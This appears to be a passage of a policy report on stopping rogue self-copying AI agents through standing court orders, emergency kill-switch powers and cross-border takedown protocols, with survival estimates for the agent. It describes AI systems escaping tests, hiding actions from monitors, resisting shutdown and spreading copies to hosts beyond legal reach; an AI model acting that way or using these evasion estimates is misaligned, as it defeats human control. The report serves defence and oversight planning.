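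Detection is harder to speed up than shutdown, though, because a rogue agent's server can look like any other customer's. Automation can also cut off innocent customers. If a monitoring program wrongly flagged one customer in 10,000 each day, a host with a million customers that acted on every alert would cut off 100 innocent ones a day. Having a person check each alert would spare most of them. At ten minutes a check, this would take about 17 hours of work a day, which two or three employees could manage. The delay would still be short enough to outpace an agent that copies itself daily. It would be too long for an agent that copies itself every few minutes, but at $10 a server such an agent would need a great deal of money.

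## Standing court orders that cover servers not yet known

In the hospital case, the prosecutor starts a new set of papers whenever the agent moves to another host. A standing order would let her add each new server to the existing order, as long as the server fit the order's description. The judge would decide once what kind of server the order covers, who may add servers to it, and what evidence they need.

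Most experience with these orders comes from football leagues and film studios trying to stop pirate streams. Pirates also move to new servers after a block, so these cases are similar enough to learn from.

An ordinary injunction often covers a fixed list of things. The one described in JURIST's *Microsoft obtains federal court order to disable malicious homoglyph domains* (2021) required registrars to disable the look-alike domains listed in an appendix to Microsoft's complaint. Such an order doesn't cover a domain the defendants register the next day. According to Microsoft's law firm, Cahill (2024), the company had to go back to court in 2024 for a supplemental injunction against three defendants in Vietnam whose bots had created hundreds of millions of fraudulent email accounts.

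A warrant permits officers to search or seize particular things, such as the 41 domain names in the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department disrupts Russian intelligence spear phishing efforts* (2024). A blocking list is a list of addresses that network companies refuse to connect to. A standing order may lead to one, but a regulator or private body can also keep one without a judge's involvement.

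### What the order has to contain

The English courts have used standing orders against unidentified servers since 2017. In *The Football Association Premier League Limited v British Telecommunications PLC* (2017), the league asked the High Court of England and Wales to order six internet service providers to block servers that streamed its matches. Earlier orders had targeted websites. By 2017, many viewers used set-top boxes that connected directly to a server's IP address, and the servers' operators changed those addresses regularly.

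Mr Justice Arnold's order therefore described the servers by what they did. The league and its contractor had to reasonably believe that a server's sole or main purpose was to give access to pirated match footage, and have no reason to believe that anyone was using it for another substantial purpose. The judge kept a third criterion secret because publishing it would have made the order easier to evade.

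The league could add servers to the block list itself. Its contractor compared streams with the match footage and could pass on a server's address almost instantly. Some of the ISPs could then block it automatically. The blocks applied only during matches. The list was reset each week, so a server dropped off unless the contractor had seen it streaming again. Every host with a blocked address received a weekly notice, and hosts, server operators and the ISPs' customers could all ask the court to change or cancel the order. The order expired at the end of the season, after about two months, so that the judge could see how well it had worked.

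The Premier League order worked well enough for the court to keep renewing it. Plusnet's *Premier League football blocking* (2025), a notice to customers, says that blocks on "(unidentified) servers" will continue through the 2026/27 season. Boxing needed a different design, because fights take place at irregular times and investigators can't watch the same servers every weekend. The judge gave them seven days of monitoring before each fight, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, so a standing order that takes effect within minutes may still need a week of investigation first.

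### Who may add a server, and how quickly

India began with a more cautious design. Before 2019, a copyright owner who found a copy of a blocked website generally had to file a new suit or add a party to the old one, as Managing IP's *India* explains. SpicyIP's *Delhi High Court Issues India’s First ‘Dynamic’ Website Blocking Injunction* (2019) describes a new procedure that let the owner ask the court's Joint Registrar, an administrative officer, to extend the existing order to the copy. In one later case before the Delhi High Court, a plaintiff applied to add defendants 50 to 70, then defendants 71 to 92 about three months later. These applications took much less work than 43 new lawsuits, but an agent that copied itself every day would have done so about 90 times between them.

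By 2026 the same court was willing to add sites without its registrar's approval. In *Union of European Football Associations versus LiveTV.sx & Ors* (2026), a Delhi High Court order, Justice Jyoti Singh ruled at the first hearing, without waiting for the 23 website defendants to answer. If UEFA finds another site during the tournament, it directly notifies domain registrars and ISPs, who must suspend or block it immediately. UEFA files affidavits about the additions afterwards, so the court can check them only after the block.

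American courts have let a court-appointed monitor approve domain seizures in place of a judge. SC Magazine's *Judge rules Fancy Bear APT must forfeit malicious domains to Microsoft* reports a default judgment and permanent injunction against a hacking group that was linked to Russian military intelligence and did not appear in court. The court appointed a retired judge as monitor, with authority to approve the seizure of newly found domains. By August 2018, Microsoft had used court-approved seizures against the group 12 times in two years and had shut down 84 websites. These figures don't show how long each approval took. In a 2024 case against another Russian group, Microsoft again expected an existing court proceeding to let it act quickly against new infrastructure, according to its *Protecting democratic institutions from cyber threats*.

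Getting the first order can be the slowest stage. In February 2025 Britain's medicines regulator unsuccessfully asked a registrar to suspend a website that sold falsified weight-loss drugs. In June the regulator turned to Novo Nordisk, which makes Ozempic. *Novo Nordisk A/S & Anor v British Telecommunications & Ors* (2026), a High Court judgment, gives the reasons for an order made on 2 October 2025, nearly eight months after the regulator's request to the registrar. The order covered that website, three others and any mirror copies.

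The company then found more than 130 other sites. In *Novo Nordisk A/S v British Telecommunications PLC* (2026), Mr Justice Adam Johnson let the company itself certify that a site meets a set of confidential criteria, after which the ISPs have to block it. He gave judgment 11 days after the hearing, and blocking each new site now takes no court time. He was sceptical at first about letting a private company police criminal offences, but the regulator's support, the regulator's own limited success and the quality of the company's monitoring helped to change his mind.

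In May 2026 the High Court granted six film studios a broader order. It covers piracy services that meet defined criteria, even under new names, according to ISPreview's *Rights Holders Gain More Control to Block UK Access* (2026). The order lasts six months, and the studios must report to the court on how it is working. The Motion Picture Association's *MPA Applauds UK High Court for Important Judicial Site Blocking Decision* (2026) cites the growing use of AI tools to generate domains as one reason for the order.

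Italy has the clearest deadline. Copyright holders enter an address into a platform called Piracy Shield, and the communications regulator orders ISPs to block it within 30 minutes, as Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues explain. These orders come from a regulator rather than a court, but they show how quickly network companies can act when the law requires them to.

| Model | Who adds an address | Who checks it first | Speed |
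|---|---|---|---|
| India, 2019 design | Joint Registrar, on application | Joint Registrar | Two batches about three months apart in one case |
| US, Fancy Bear case | Monitor, at Microsoft's request | Monitor | 12 rounds of seizures in two years |
| India, UEFA order of 2026 | UEFA | Nobody outside UEFA | "Immediately" |
| England, Premier League | The league | Nobody outside the league and its contractor | Close to real time during matches |
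| England, Novo Nordisk | The company | Nobody outside the company | No deadline in the public judgments |
| Italy, Piracy Shield | Copyright holders, through the regulator | No judge | 30 minutes |

### Who gets blocked by mistake

The best evidence of wrongful blocking also comes from Piracy Shield. Sommese and colleagues reconstructed its activity from a leaked list. In June 2025 it was blocking 10,918 IP addresses and 18,849 domains, and the researchers confirmed that more than 500 blocked websites had nothing to do with streaming, according to Piracy Monitor's *Italy*. That is about one unrelated website for every 22 blocked addresses, though these websites were probably concentrated on a much smaller number of shared addresses.

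Most of the damage came from blocking IP addresses that many websites shared. Techdirt's *Italy’s Piracy Shield Moving From Digital Farce To National Tragedy* reports that one blocked address belonged to Cloudflare, which carries traffic for other people's websites, and was associated with more than 40 million domains. Another block cut off 19 Albanian websites on a single address. Techdirt's *Research: Italy’s Piracy Shield Is Just As Big A Disaster As Everyone Predicted* lists a car mechanic, an accountant and a nunnery among the Italian victims. Piracy Shield also blocked an address that Telecom Italia was using to tell people that a site was blocked.

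In a much simpler mistake in October 2024, someone entered a Google Drive domain into the platform and nobody stopped the entry, according to TorrentFreak's *Google Drive Blackout in Italy After Another Major Anti-Piracy Blunder*.

A change in the law that month let victims ask for unblocking, but slides from a talk at the IETF, an internet standards body, point out that victims have only five days to ask and that the list isn't public. The owner of a small hotel whose website is blocked might need longer than that to find out why Italian customers had disappeared. The same change let the regulator block addresses used mainly for illegal activity, whereas previously it could block only those used exclusively for it. The slides also criticise the lack of any clear expiry date or review.

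Old blocks were also a problem in Germany, where some stayed in place after the blocked websites had gone offline, according to Bird & Bird's *DNS blocking in practice*. Since July 2025, copyright owners there have needed a court decision before the ISPs' joint scheme will block a site.

England's record looks far better. When Mr Justice Arnold renewed the Premier League's order in *The Football Association Premier League Ltd v British Telecommunications Plc & Ors* (2018), the league gave evidence that checks had found no wrongful blocking. UEFA's order, in *Union Des Associations Européennes De Football v British Telecommunications Plc & Ors* (2017), had added a fourth criterion as a further safeguard. The limits on time and purpose probably make English orders safer, because a streaming server uses so much bandwidth that its operator rarely runs anything else on it. But the evidence of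 no wrongful blocking came from the league itself, nobody opposed it in court, and the list of servers is secret. Independent researchers found Italy's errors only because someone had leaked the Italian list.

Wrongly suspending a server can do more harm than wrongly blocking a website, because the server stops working everywhere instead of being unreachable in one country, and a customer without backups might lose data. A standing order for shutdowns therefore needs stricter proof than an order to block football streams, or at least a first step that the host can easily reverse, such as pausing the server and keeping its disk.

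### Suing an agent that nobody owns

Plaintiffs in American courts often sue unidentified defendants, like those in the Miami malware case, as "John Does", and can win by default if the defendants don't answer. In *Microsoft Corporation v. John Does 1-2* (2021), a federal court in Virginia bound the two unknown defendants and anyone "in active concert or participation" with them. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) records a case in which a judge let Microsoft seize a website that unknown people had allegedly used to get around the safeguards on AI services.

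A hospital could sue the agent's unknown operator in the same way. But if the agent rented the server on its own after its owner died, there may be no legal wrongdoer, because an agent isn't a legal person.

English law comes closer to covering servers not yet known, because an order there binds the company whose service someone is misusing. A judge can make an order against a company that is innocently mixed up in another party's civil or criminal wrong. In 2023, in a case about unauthorised Traveller camps, the Supreme Court also approved "newcomer" injunctions, which bind people who are unknown and may not yet have decided to do anything unlawful. But a newcomer is a person who eventually turns up, and no court has yet decided whether a wrong with no legal person behind it would be enough for an order.

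A court would probably grant such an order even if the attacker was software. In his survey of the case law in the Novo Nordisk judgment, Mr Justice Mellor emphasises that judges can adapt injunctions to new circumstances where they need to avoid injustice. A judge who had heard about failing hospital networks would be unlikely to refuse help because no person was directing the attack.

A court order is harder to obtain when the agent has harmed nobody. Mr Justice Johnson accepted Novo Nordisk's role partly because the company was a victim of the offences, and a private applicant that had suffered no harm might not be accepted. The Attorney General and local authorities can sometimes obtain injunctions in the public interest, so they would be more plausible applicants.

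Another weakness of default judgments is that no opponent tests the evidence. An innocent customer whose server resembles the agent's is unlikely to hear about the case before losing the server. The court could appoint a lawyer to argue for such customers at the first hearing, and have the monitor check servers later added to the order against the lawyer's objections.

### A description that fits only the agent

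A description such as "any server running an autonomous AI agent" would cover thousands of businesses. Naming the model would be no better, because anyone may lawfully download an open model's weights. Traffic patterns wouldn't identify the agent either.

A workable description would have to connect each new server to an instance that investigators had already proved took part in the attack. It might require that the server holds the same private wallet key or the same distinctive instruction files, and that the applicant knows of no other substantial use for the server. A file fingerprint, a short code computed from a file's contents, would let a host search for the files without reading anything else. But changing one character in a file changes its fingerprint, and a copy with its own wallet might share no key with the original.

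The EU's Court of Justice faced a similar problem with online posts in *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland*, decided in October 2019. An Austrian politician wanted Facebook to remove an insulting post and later posts like it. The court held that a judge may order a host to remove content equivalent to what the judge has already found unlawful, as long as the host doesn't have to assess the differences itself. Mr Justice Johnson cited the case for the point that an order can cover future wrongs of an equivalent kind.

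If courts applied that test to servers, an exact key or file would pass easily, but "software that behaves like the agent" would not, because each host would have to decide for itself what counted. Someone else, such as a technical expert working for the court monitor, would have to decide instead, and the time this took would add to the delay.

Pirate streams are also much easier to check from outside than agents. Anyone can compare a stream with the match, but an agent's files are inside a rented machine that often only the host can inspect. The applicant might be able to prove that an address had attacked a hospital, but would need the host's help to show that the agent was running there. Even with that proof, the Premier League's second criterion would exclude a hijacked machine that a clinic was still using for its appointments.

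### A blocked server keeps running

All the English orders described above require ISPs to block their customers' access to an address, but the server stays online. The Premier League turned to ISPs because almost all the hosts were abroad, and a substantial number refused to act on its notices while others acted too late to affect the match.

For piracy, blocking can be enough, because a stream that hardly anyone can watch makes little money even if it stays online. *Utv Software Communication Ltd. vs 1337X.To And Ors* (2019), the judgment that introduced dynamic injunctions in India, quotes a study of 58,809 British internet users around the time that ISPs blocked 53 piracy sites in November 2014. Visits to those sites fell by about 90%, and the users' total piracy fell by 22%. Later English cases found an average fall of 98% in British visitors to blocked sites.

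A rogue agent doesn't need people to visit its server. If six British ISPs blocked the server's address, their customers would have some protection from direct attacks from that server, but the agent could keep calling its model, paying for its server and attacking everyone else. The percentages above are therefore a poor guide to how well a standing order would stop a rogue agent. Blocking would do more if the carrier connecting the server to the internet cut off all the server's traffic.

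Seizing domains doesn't help much either, since an agent can work from a bare IP address. RedVDS's rented machines kept running after Microsoft took its domains. The order could stop the agent only if it required the host to suspend the account.

None of the working models requires hosting companies to suspend servers that nobody has yet identified. A judge could make such an order by making the large hosting companies respondents at the start, as the Premier League did with the ISPs, and requiring each company to suspend any server that meets the order's description once it receives a notice. The companies might agree to this if the applicant paid their costs, which is one reason the ISPs didn't oppose Novo Nordisk. But the six ISPs in the English cases serve most British households, while an agent can choose among a very large number of hosts worldwide, most of which would not be parties.

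### Orders with worldwide effect

A court can give orders to a company that does business in its jurisdiction, even about what the company does elsewhere. The leading example is *Google v Equustek*. Equustek, a small technology company in British Columbia, accused a former distributor, Datalink, of passing off Equustek's products as its own. Datalink ignored court orders and kept selling from an unknown location. Google removed hundreds of Datalink's web pages from the Canadian version of its search engine, but Datalink moved the material to new pages.

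In June 2014 a judge in British Columbia ordered Google to remove Datalink's websites from its search results worldwide. Google appealed, and in June 2017 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the order by seven votes to two. The majority thought an order limited to Canada would be useless because most of Datalink's sales were abroad. They added that Google could ask for the order to be changed if obeying it would break another country's law.

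Google then went to a federal court in California, which ruled in November 2017 that the order was unenforceable in the United States because it conflicted with a US statute that protects online services from liability for other people's content. The Canadian court refused to withdraw the order in 2018, because the American ruling didn't mean that Google would break US law by obeying its order. So the order remained binding in Canada, where Google had a business to protect.

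In *Glawischnig-Piesczek*, the EU court held that European law doesn't prevent a national judge from ordering the removal of content worldwide, within the limits of international law. The court left that decision to national courts and could not oblige countries outside the EU to cooperate.

These cases suggest that a standing order aimed at a rogue agent could cover every data centre of a large hosting company with offices in the court's country. Closing one customer's account also interferes less with other countries than changing search results worldwide, though a government might still object to a foreign judge switching off machines on its territory. A host with no business in the court's country has little reason to obey. The Delhi order of 2026 is addressed to registrars in several countries, including the government of Tonga. An Indian judge would need another country's help to punish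 a registrar that ignored the order and had no assets or business in India.

### The delays that remain

A standing order removes most of the legal delay for the second server and every later one, if the host is within the court's reach. How much it removes depends on who approves the additions. Suppose investigators need a day to find each later server, the host suspends it within 30 minutes of a valid notice, and each instance makes one copy a day. For some example approval times, the birth–death model gives the following chances that the line descended from one instance dies out.

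| How a new server joins the order | Time for approval | Takedown time | Chance that the line dies out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant certifies it | None | 24.5 hours | 98% |
| A court monitor approves it | 1 day | 48.5 hours | 49% |
| A court officer approves it | 7 days | About 8 days | 12% |
| A judge makes a new order | 21 days | About 22 days | 5% |

The order that works best against the agent is therefore the one that requires the least checking beforehand, but minimal checking also led Italy to block Google Drive. A good compromise would be an independent monitor who could answer within an hour at any time of day and who would check each server before the host suspended it. The takedown time would then be 25.5 hours, and the line would have a 94% chance of dying out. Finding the server would take a day of that time, and no court order can shorten the search much.

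For the first server, someone still has to discover the agent, collect the evidence and persuade a judge to make the original order. In the Novo Nordisk case, the steps after discovery took most of a year. Judges also normally require an actual or threatened wrong before making any order, so the hospitals could not have obtained one before anyone knew the agent existed.

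## Emergency powers and cross-border protocols agreed in advance

Parliament or Congress can create an emergency power long before any hospital is under attack, whereas a court has to wait for someone to bring a case. The power lets an official act first and answer to a court later. Two countries that each have such a power can agree on how either may ask the other to use it. The domestic power has to come first, because a government can't promise its partners something its officials have no authority to do.

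Governments without a suitable power tend to improvise. The US Department of Commerce used an export law to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models because of their hacking abilities, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), a press release from Congressman Ted Lieu's office. Lieu's office calls this use of the law awkward and gives it as one reason for the bill.

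### The AI Kill Switch Act

The bill is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Lieu, a Democrat, wrote with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. The US House of Representatives lists it as H.R. 9917, introduced on 23 July 2026. The bill would give the main power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would act through the director of the US cybersecurity agency, CISA.

The bill covers AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It applies to companies that operate such a system, offer it to others through an API or similar service, and earn at least $500 million a year from it, counting their affiliates. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The Secretary would have to update these definitions by rule within 90 days and then every year.

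Each company would have to be able to stop its model from running, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the whole system down. Lieu's office also lists throttling, or slowing the system, as a requirement, but the bill only requires the Secretary to consider it, along with other milder measures.

The Secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that one of four things had happened outside structured testing:

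- The system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system did something its developer or operator did not intend, and this killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in damage.
- The system hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

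Brad Carson, whose organisation Americans for Responsible Innovation supports the bill, describes it as a power to act on a credible risk of catastrophe. The bill requires an incident to have already occurred, but this may matter little in practice, because three of the four triggers don't require any harm. A model hiding a single action from its monitors would qualify as an incident. This trigger is very broad, and its main limit is that the order must be proportionate to the incident.

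A company that receives an order has to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it has obeyed. The bill sets no deadline for the shutdown, so the Secretary would presumably put one in the order. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the Secretary then has five days to answer, so a company that used the full 48 hours could wait a week for its first answer. The order stays in force meanwhile, and if the Secretary doesn't answer in time, the request counts as refused. The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

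Disobeying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. At that rate, 25 days of penalties would equal the $500 million in revenue that brings a company under the bill. But the Secretary can impose a penalty only after notice and a hearing, so it works better as a deterrent than as a way to stop a system immediately. The government could also ask a district court to intervene. The bill sets no expiry date for orders and provides no compensation for customers who lose service by mistake.

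### Copies that the developer can't switch off

If a rogue agent depends on an API, the Act could work well across borders. Suppose the agent that attacked the hospitals calls an American company's model from a server in another country. The Secretary could order the company to suspend the agent's account without needing the foreign host to act, and the agent would stop unless it had another model to switch to.

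An order to the developer does nothing to stop a self-hosted agent. The host in the second country rents out servers and isn't a large AI company, so it would almost certainly fall outside the bill. So would an American hosting company that rented a machine to an unknown customer and had no AI service. The small Qwen models that copied themselves in Palisade's experiment probably cost far less than $100 million to develop, and anyone can download them. The bill lets the Secretary investigate outside the United States where applicable law allows it, but an investigation wouldn't shut down a foreign server.

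The Act might not have covered the July 2026 incident, which Lieu's office cites as another reason for the bill. OpenAI's agents escaped from a structured test, and the bill excludes incidents in structured testing, though the government could argue that Hugging Face's servers were never part of the test. One of the models was also unreleased, whereas the bill covers companies because of the systems they offer to others. Congress could narrow the testing exclusion by adding that an incident counts as soon as a system acts outside its test environment.

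Reporting could also be slow, because a company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. If officials first heard of an agent that way, and each instance made one copy of itself a day, then under the birth–death model the agent and its copies would have at most a 7% chance of all dying out before officials could act. The company itself could act much sooner.

### Britain's data-centre amendment

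The British proposal covers data centres as well as AI systems, so it comes closer to reaching a self-hosted agent. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that 11 MPs and the campaign group ControlAI backed Labour MP Alex Sobel's amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Sobel told the Commons on 2 June that "there is no big red button to shut down a data centre" (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*, 2026).

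*Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (Sobel, 2026) would let ministers take powers to order the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system in it. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an important network had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the result was a catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risks include large-scale disruption of essential services, serious damage to national security and severe, large-scale harm to human life. The minister wouldn't have to prove that the AI had acted on its own.

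Several of its safeguards are stronger than those in the American bill. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate. A data centre could ask the High Court to cancel the requirements or order compensation. Operators would also have to install the necessary equipment, set up secure channels for receiving orders and hold regular emergency exercises. Computer Weekly reports that operators would get as much notice as possible of a shutdown, but the amendment only requires written notice after the government has acted. Acting without advance notice would be faster but worse for innocent customers.

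The amendment has a gap that matters for rogue agents. It applies to an AI system that a data centre makes available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to essential services. A rogue agent running on one rented server isn't available to anyone, so if it attacked a hospital, the data centre's lawyer could argue that the power didn't apply. The government might reply that many people use the same underlying model, but this wouldn't help if few others used the agent's model.

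Parliament has not made this proposal law. The Commons had not considered the amendment by 3 June. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that when the Commons debated the bill on 16 June, it voted on three amendments and rejected one on digital sovereignty by 255 votes to 77. The House of Lords then took up the idea of a kill switch. ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* describes an amendment from the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones, who called such powers a "vital safety net".

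In September, the Cabinet Office opposed a "kill switch" for dangerous AI, according to a BBC report cited in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). The department's spokesperson said that blocking models in the UK wouldn't stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. However, Howse (2026) wrote on 4 September, in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks.

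The government then proposed its own clause on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the clause is meant to help the government understand AI security incidents and prevent them from recurring, with detailed rules to follow after consultation. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. The developer of a model used by an energy company or data centre could count as a critical supplier. Smith objects that Parliament had little chance to examine the clause, and that Britain depends on American and Chinese models whose developers may delay releasing them if regulation increases. Inspecting a foreign developer might produce useful evidence, but it wouldn't let British officials switch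 off a foreign server.

### Where the proposals stand

Three newer proposals before Congress focus mainly on developers: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the publication Transformer, says that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions that harm third parties, which would give them a strong reason to keep control of their agents. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

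| Proposal | Who it mainly applies to | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Large AI developers | Introduced on 23 July; not law |
| FRONTIER Act (US) | AI developers | Revised proposal; not law |
| MONITOR Act (US) | AI developers | Proposed; not law |
| SAFE AI Act (US) | AI developers | Discussion draft; not law |
| Sobel's amendment (UK) | Data centres and the AI systems in them | Not law |
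| Government clause (UK) | Essential services' AI suppliers, including foreign ones | Tabled on 19 October; not yet law |

The American bills that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. In Britain, the Commons considered the Lords' changes to the cyber bill on 24 November, and the Lords are due to take it up again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). None of the six proposals would let officials in one country have a server switched off in another.

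### What governments have to settle beforehand

An emergency protocol could fill that gap by letting the prosecutor in the hospital case skip the arguments that officials would otherwise have while the agent was moving. It has to specify what triggers it, what standard of evidence applies, who may make a request, what they may ask for, how soon the other side must act, who reviews the decision afterwards and who pays for mistakes.

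Leaving out any one of these can stop the process. A duty officer who has never heard of the prosecutor will want to check her authority. A host that might have to compensate an innocent customer will call its lawyers, who may not answer until morning, before it does anything to the server.

The Council of Europe's cybercrime convention already requires each of the dozens of countries that have joined it to keep a contact point open day and night, so the prosecutor could reach someone at any hour. The convention's main emergency measure, though, is to preserve data. The contact point could help prevent anyone from deleting the agent's files, but preserving them wouldn't stop the agent from using them.

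### The EU's one-hour removal order

The fastest binding cross-border order comes from the EU's regulation on terrorist content online, which has applied since June 2022. An authority in one member state can order a hosting service in another to remove a post or file, or block access to it throughout the EU, within one hour of receiving the order. The order goes directly to the company, and no court or ministry in the company's own country has to approve it first.

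The regulation makes this possible by settling most of the details in advance. Each member state names the authorities that may issue orders. Every hosting service the regulation covers must keep a contact point for receiving them, and a company outside the EU that offers services there must appoint a legal representative inside it. Each order follows a standard form that gives the content's exact web address and the reasons for calling it terrorist content. Systematic or persistent failure to comply can cost a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover.

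The company's home state can review the order afterwards. The authority sends a copy to its counterpart there, which has 72 hours to examine it on its own initiative. The company, or whoever posted the content, can also request a review within 48 hours. If the home state finds a serious or manifest breach of the regulation or of fundamental rights, the order loses its effect and the company must restore the content. It can do so because it has to keep removed content for six months.

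The delay can be longer than the hour. Except in an emergency, an authority must explain the procedure to a company at least 12 hours before first sending it an order. A company also gets more time if it can't obey for technical or operational reasons that aren't its fault. The extra time is fair to a small host whose only employee is asleep, but it would also help an agent running on that host's server.

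A European Commission report of February 2024 found that six member states had issued at least 349 removal orders by the end of 2023, and that companies acted quickly on the great majority. This is good evidence that hosts can obey a foreign authority within hours when the law requires it. It is weaker evidence about rogue agents, because an official can check a video from outside more easily than a rented server, and deleting a video by mistake does less damage than shutting down a server by mistake.

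### INTERPOL's payment stops

INTERPOL, the international police organisation, has had a looser arrangement for money since 2022. Its Global Rapid Intervention of Payments mechanism, or I-GRIP, lets police ask another country to trace or temporarily hold the proceeds of a suspected crime. Requests go through the INTERPOL bureaus that member countries already run. INTERPOL can't give orders to banks, so the receiving country decides under its own law whether to act.

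In July 2024 a commodity firm in Singapore received an email that appeared to come from a supplier and gave new bank details. On 19 July the firm sent $42.3 million to an account in Timor-Leste. Four days later the real supplier asked where its money was, and the firm went to the police. Singapore's police requested help through I-GRIP, and on 25 July they learned that Timor-Leste had withheld $39 million, or 92% of the money. Authorities there later arrested seven people and recovered more than $2 million.

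Stopping the payment took about two days after the police learned of it, even though no treaty bound Timor-Leste to a deadline. INTERPOL said in August 2024 that its stop-payment mechanism had helped police intercept more than $500 million since its launch. It has not said how many requests failed, so the total doesn't show how likely a request is to succeed.

A request like this could also help against a rogue agent that keeps money at an exchange or receives it through a bank, especially if several instances share that money. In an operation that INTERPOL coordinated from April to August 2025, police froze nearly 400 cryptocurrency wallets. But an agent that has already paid a month's server rent can keep running until the month ends.

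### A protocol for rogue agents

Nobody appears to have published an agreement of this kind for AI loss of control. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues, treats loss of control as an emergency planning problem, from detecting an incident to escalating and containing it. Colgan and colleagues adopt its definition of loss of control, under which human oversight "fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI". They distinguish this from misuse by a person and from ordinary system failure, because in both of those cases there is an owner officials can order to act. Their white paper does not cover international coordination.

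Britain has since begun to prepare at home. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament on 12 October that the government would establish a specialist capability to respond to major incidents involving AI agents. Such a team could be Britain's point of contact under a cross-border protocol if other countries had teams it could call.

The last column of the table below lists one set of terms that might work. The deadline and later review come from the EU, and the temporary hold comes from INTERPOL.

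| Term | EU removal order | INTERPOL payment stop | Possible terms for a rogue agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Terrorist content, as EU law defines it | Suspected proceeds of crime | A continuing attack on essential services |
| Evidence | Exact web address and reasons | Details of the payment and the suspected crime | Attack logs, and a key or file that ties the server to a known instance |
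| Caller | An authority that each state has named | Police, through INTERPOL's national bureaus | One office in each state, on duty day and night |
| Act | Remove or block the content | Trace or hold the money | Pause the server and keep its disk and memory |
| Deadline | One hour | None in common | One hour |
| Review | Host's state, within 72 hours | Under national law | A judge in the host's state, within 72 hours |
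| Mistakes | Host restores the content | Under national law | Host resumes the server, and the requesting state compensates the customer |

The host can easily reverse a pause. Keeping the memory as well as the disk would preserve evidence that an ordinary shutdown might erase, including keys that lead to other instances. Making the requesting state pay gives it a reason to check its evidence and protects a host that acts in good faith.

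The trigger deliberately doesn't depend on whether the agent is out of control, because Colgan and colleagues warn that officials might not agree on that quickly enough. A duty officer can check much sooner whether a server is attacking a hospital and whether it has a known wallet key. With such a narrow trigger, the protocol wouldn't cover an agent that had harmed nobody, or the first server in an attack, unless investigators had already found the agent's files or keys. States could use a slower procedure that requires more evidence for those cases.

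### States outside the agreement

An agent doesn't have to stay in countries that have signed. Suppose member states shut down an instance in L(in) days on average and other states take L(out) days. If each instance makes c copies a day and a share u of new copies goes to hosts outside the agreement, an average instance makes

m = c × [(1 − u) × L(in) + u × L(out)]

copies. The agent's line is certain to die out only if m is 1 or less.

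Suppose each instance of an agent copies itself every two days. Member states take a day to find an instance and two more hours to stop it, while other states take 21 days to do both. The agent can then survive if more than about 5% of its copies run in states outside the agreement. An agent that chose its hosts carefully could easily exceed that share.

This objection is strong, but the same formula gives a partial answer. If the other states took three days instead of 21, the agent would have to send about 48% of its copies there. Persuading non-members to answer urgent requests in a few days could therefore do more good than signing up several more countries with few hosts. INTERPOL's mechanism is a useful model because Timor-Leste acted within two days without having promised to meet a deadline.

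Secrecy rules could make such help harder to get. Telecompaper reports that the British government plans to limit international information sharing under the cyber bill to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. That group includes Canada, the United States and Finland, but not India, the fourth country in Palisade's experiment. If an agent moved to India, British officials might need another legal route to pass on what a data centre had reported.

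### False alarms, forged requests and political misuse

If rogue agents are rare, most of even an accurate test's alarms will be false. Suppose one in every 1,000 suspicious servers runs a rogue agent, and a test flags 99% of those servers but also 1% of the others. Only about 9% of the flagged servers would be running a rogue agent. If a second office then applied an equally accurate test to separate evidence, about 91% of the servers flagged by both tests would be running one. The second figure assumes that the tests' errors are independent, because two offices reading the same misleading log would make the same mistake.

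An agent or a criminal might also forge a request to take a competitor or a defender offline. Business Quarter points out that genuine incident warnings can look much like fraud, and cites a survey in which 46% of UK adults had questioned whether a message they received was genuine. A host should have the same doubts about an urgent overnight message from a foreign ministry. The secure channels in Sobel's amendment would help, as long as the host also had a number to call back.

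A government could misuse a protocol without forging anything, by describing a critic's website as a rogue agent or exaggerating an incident to damage a foreign company. INTERPOL's constitution bars it from political activity, but governments have still used its wanted-person notices against opponents, so a written prohibition is not enough by itself. Requiring evidence of an attack on essential services makes a false claim harder to support, and the host's state should be able to lift a pause at once if that evidence is missing.

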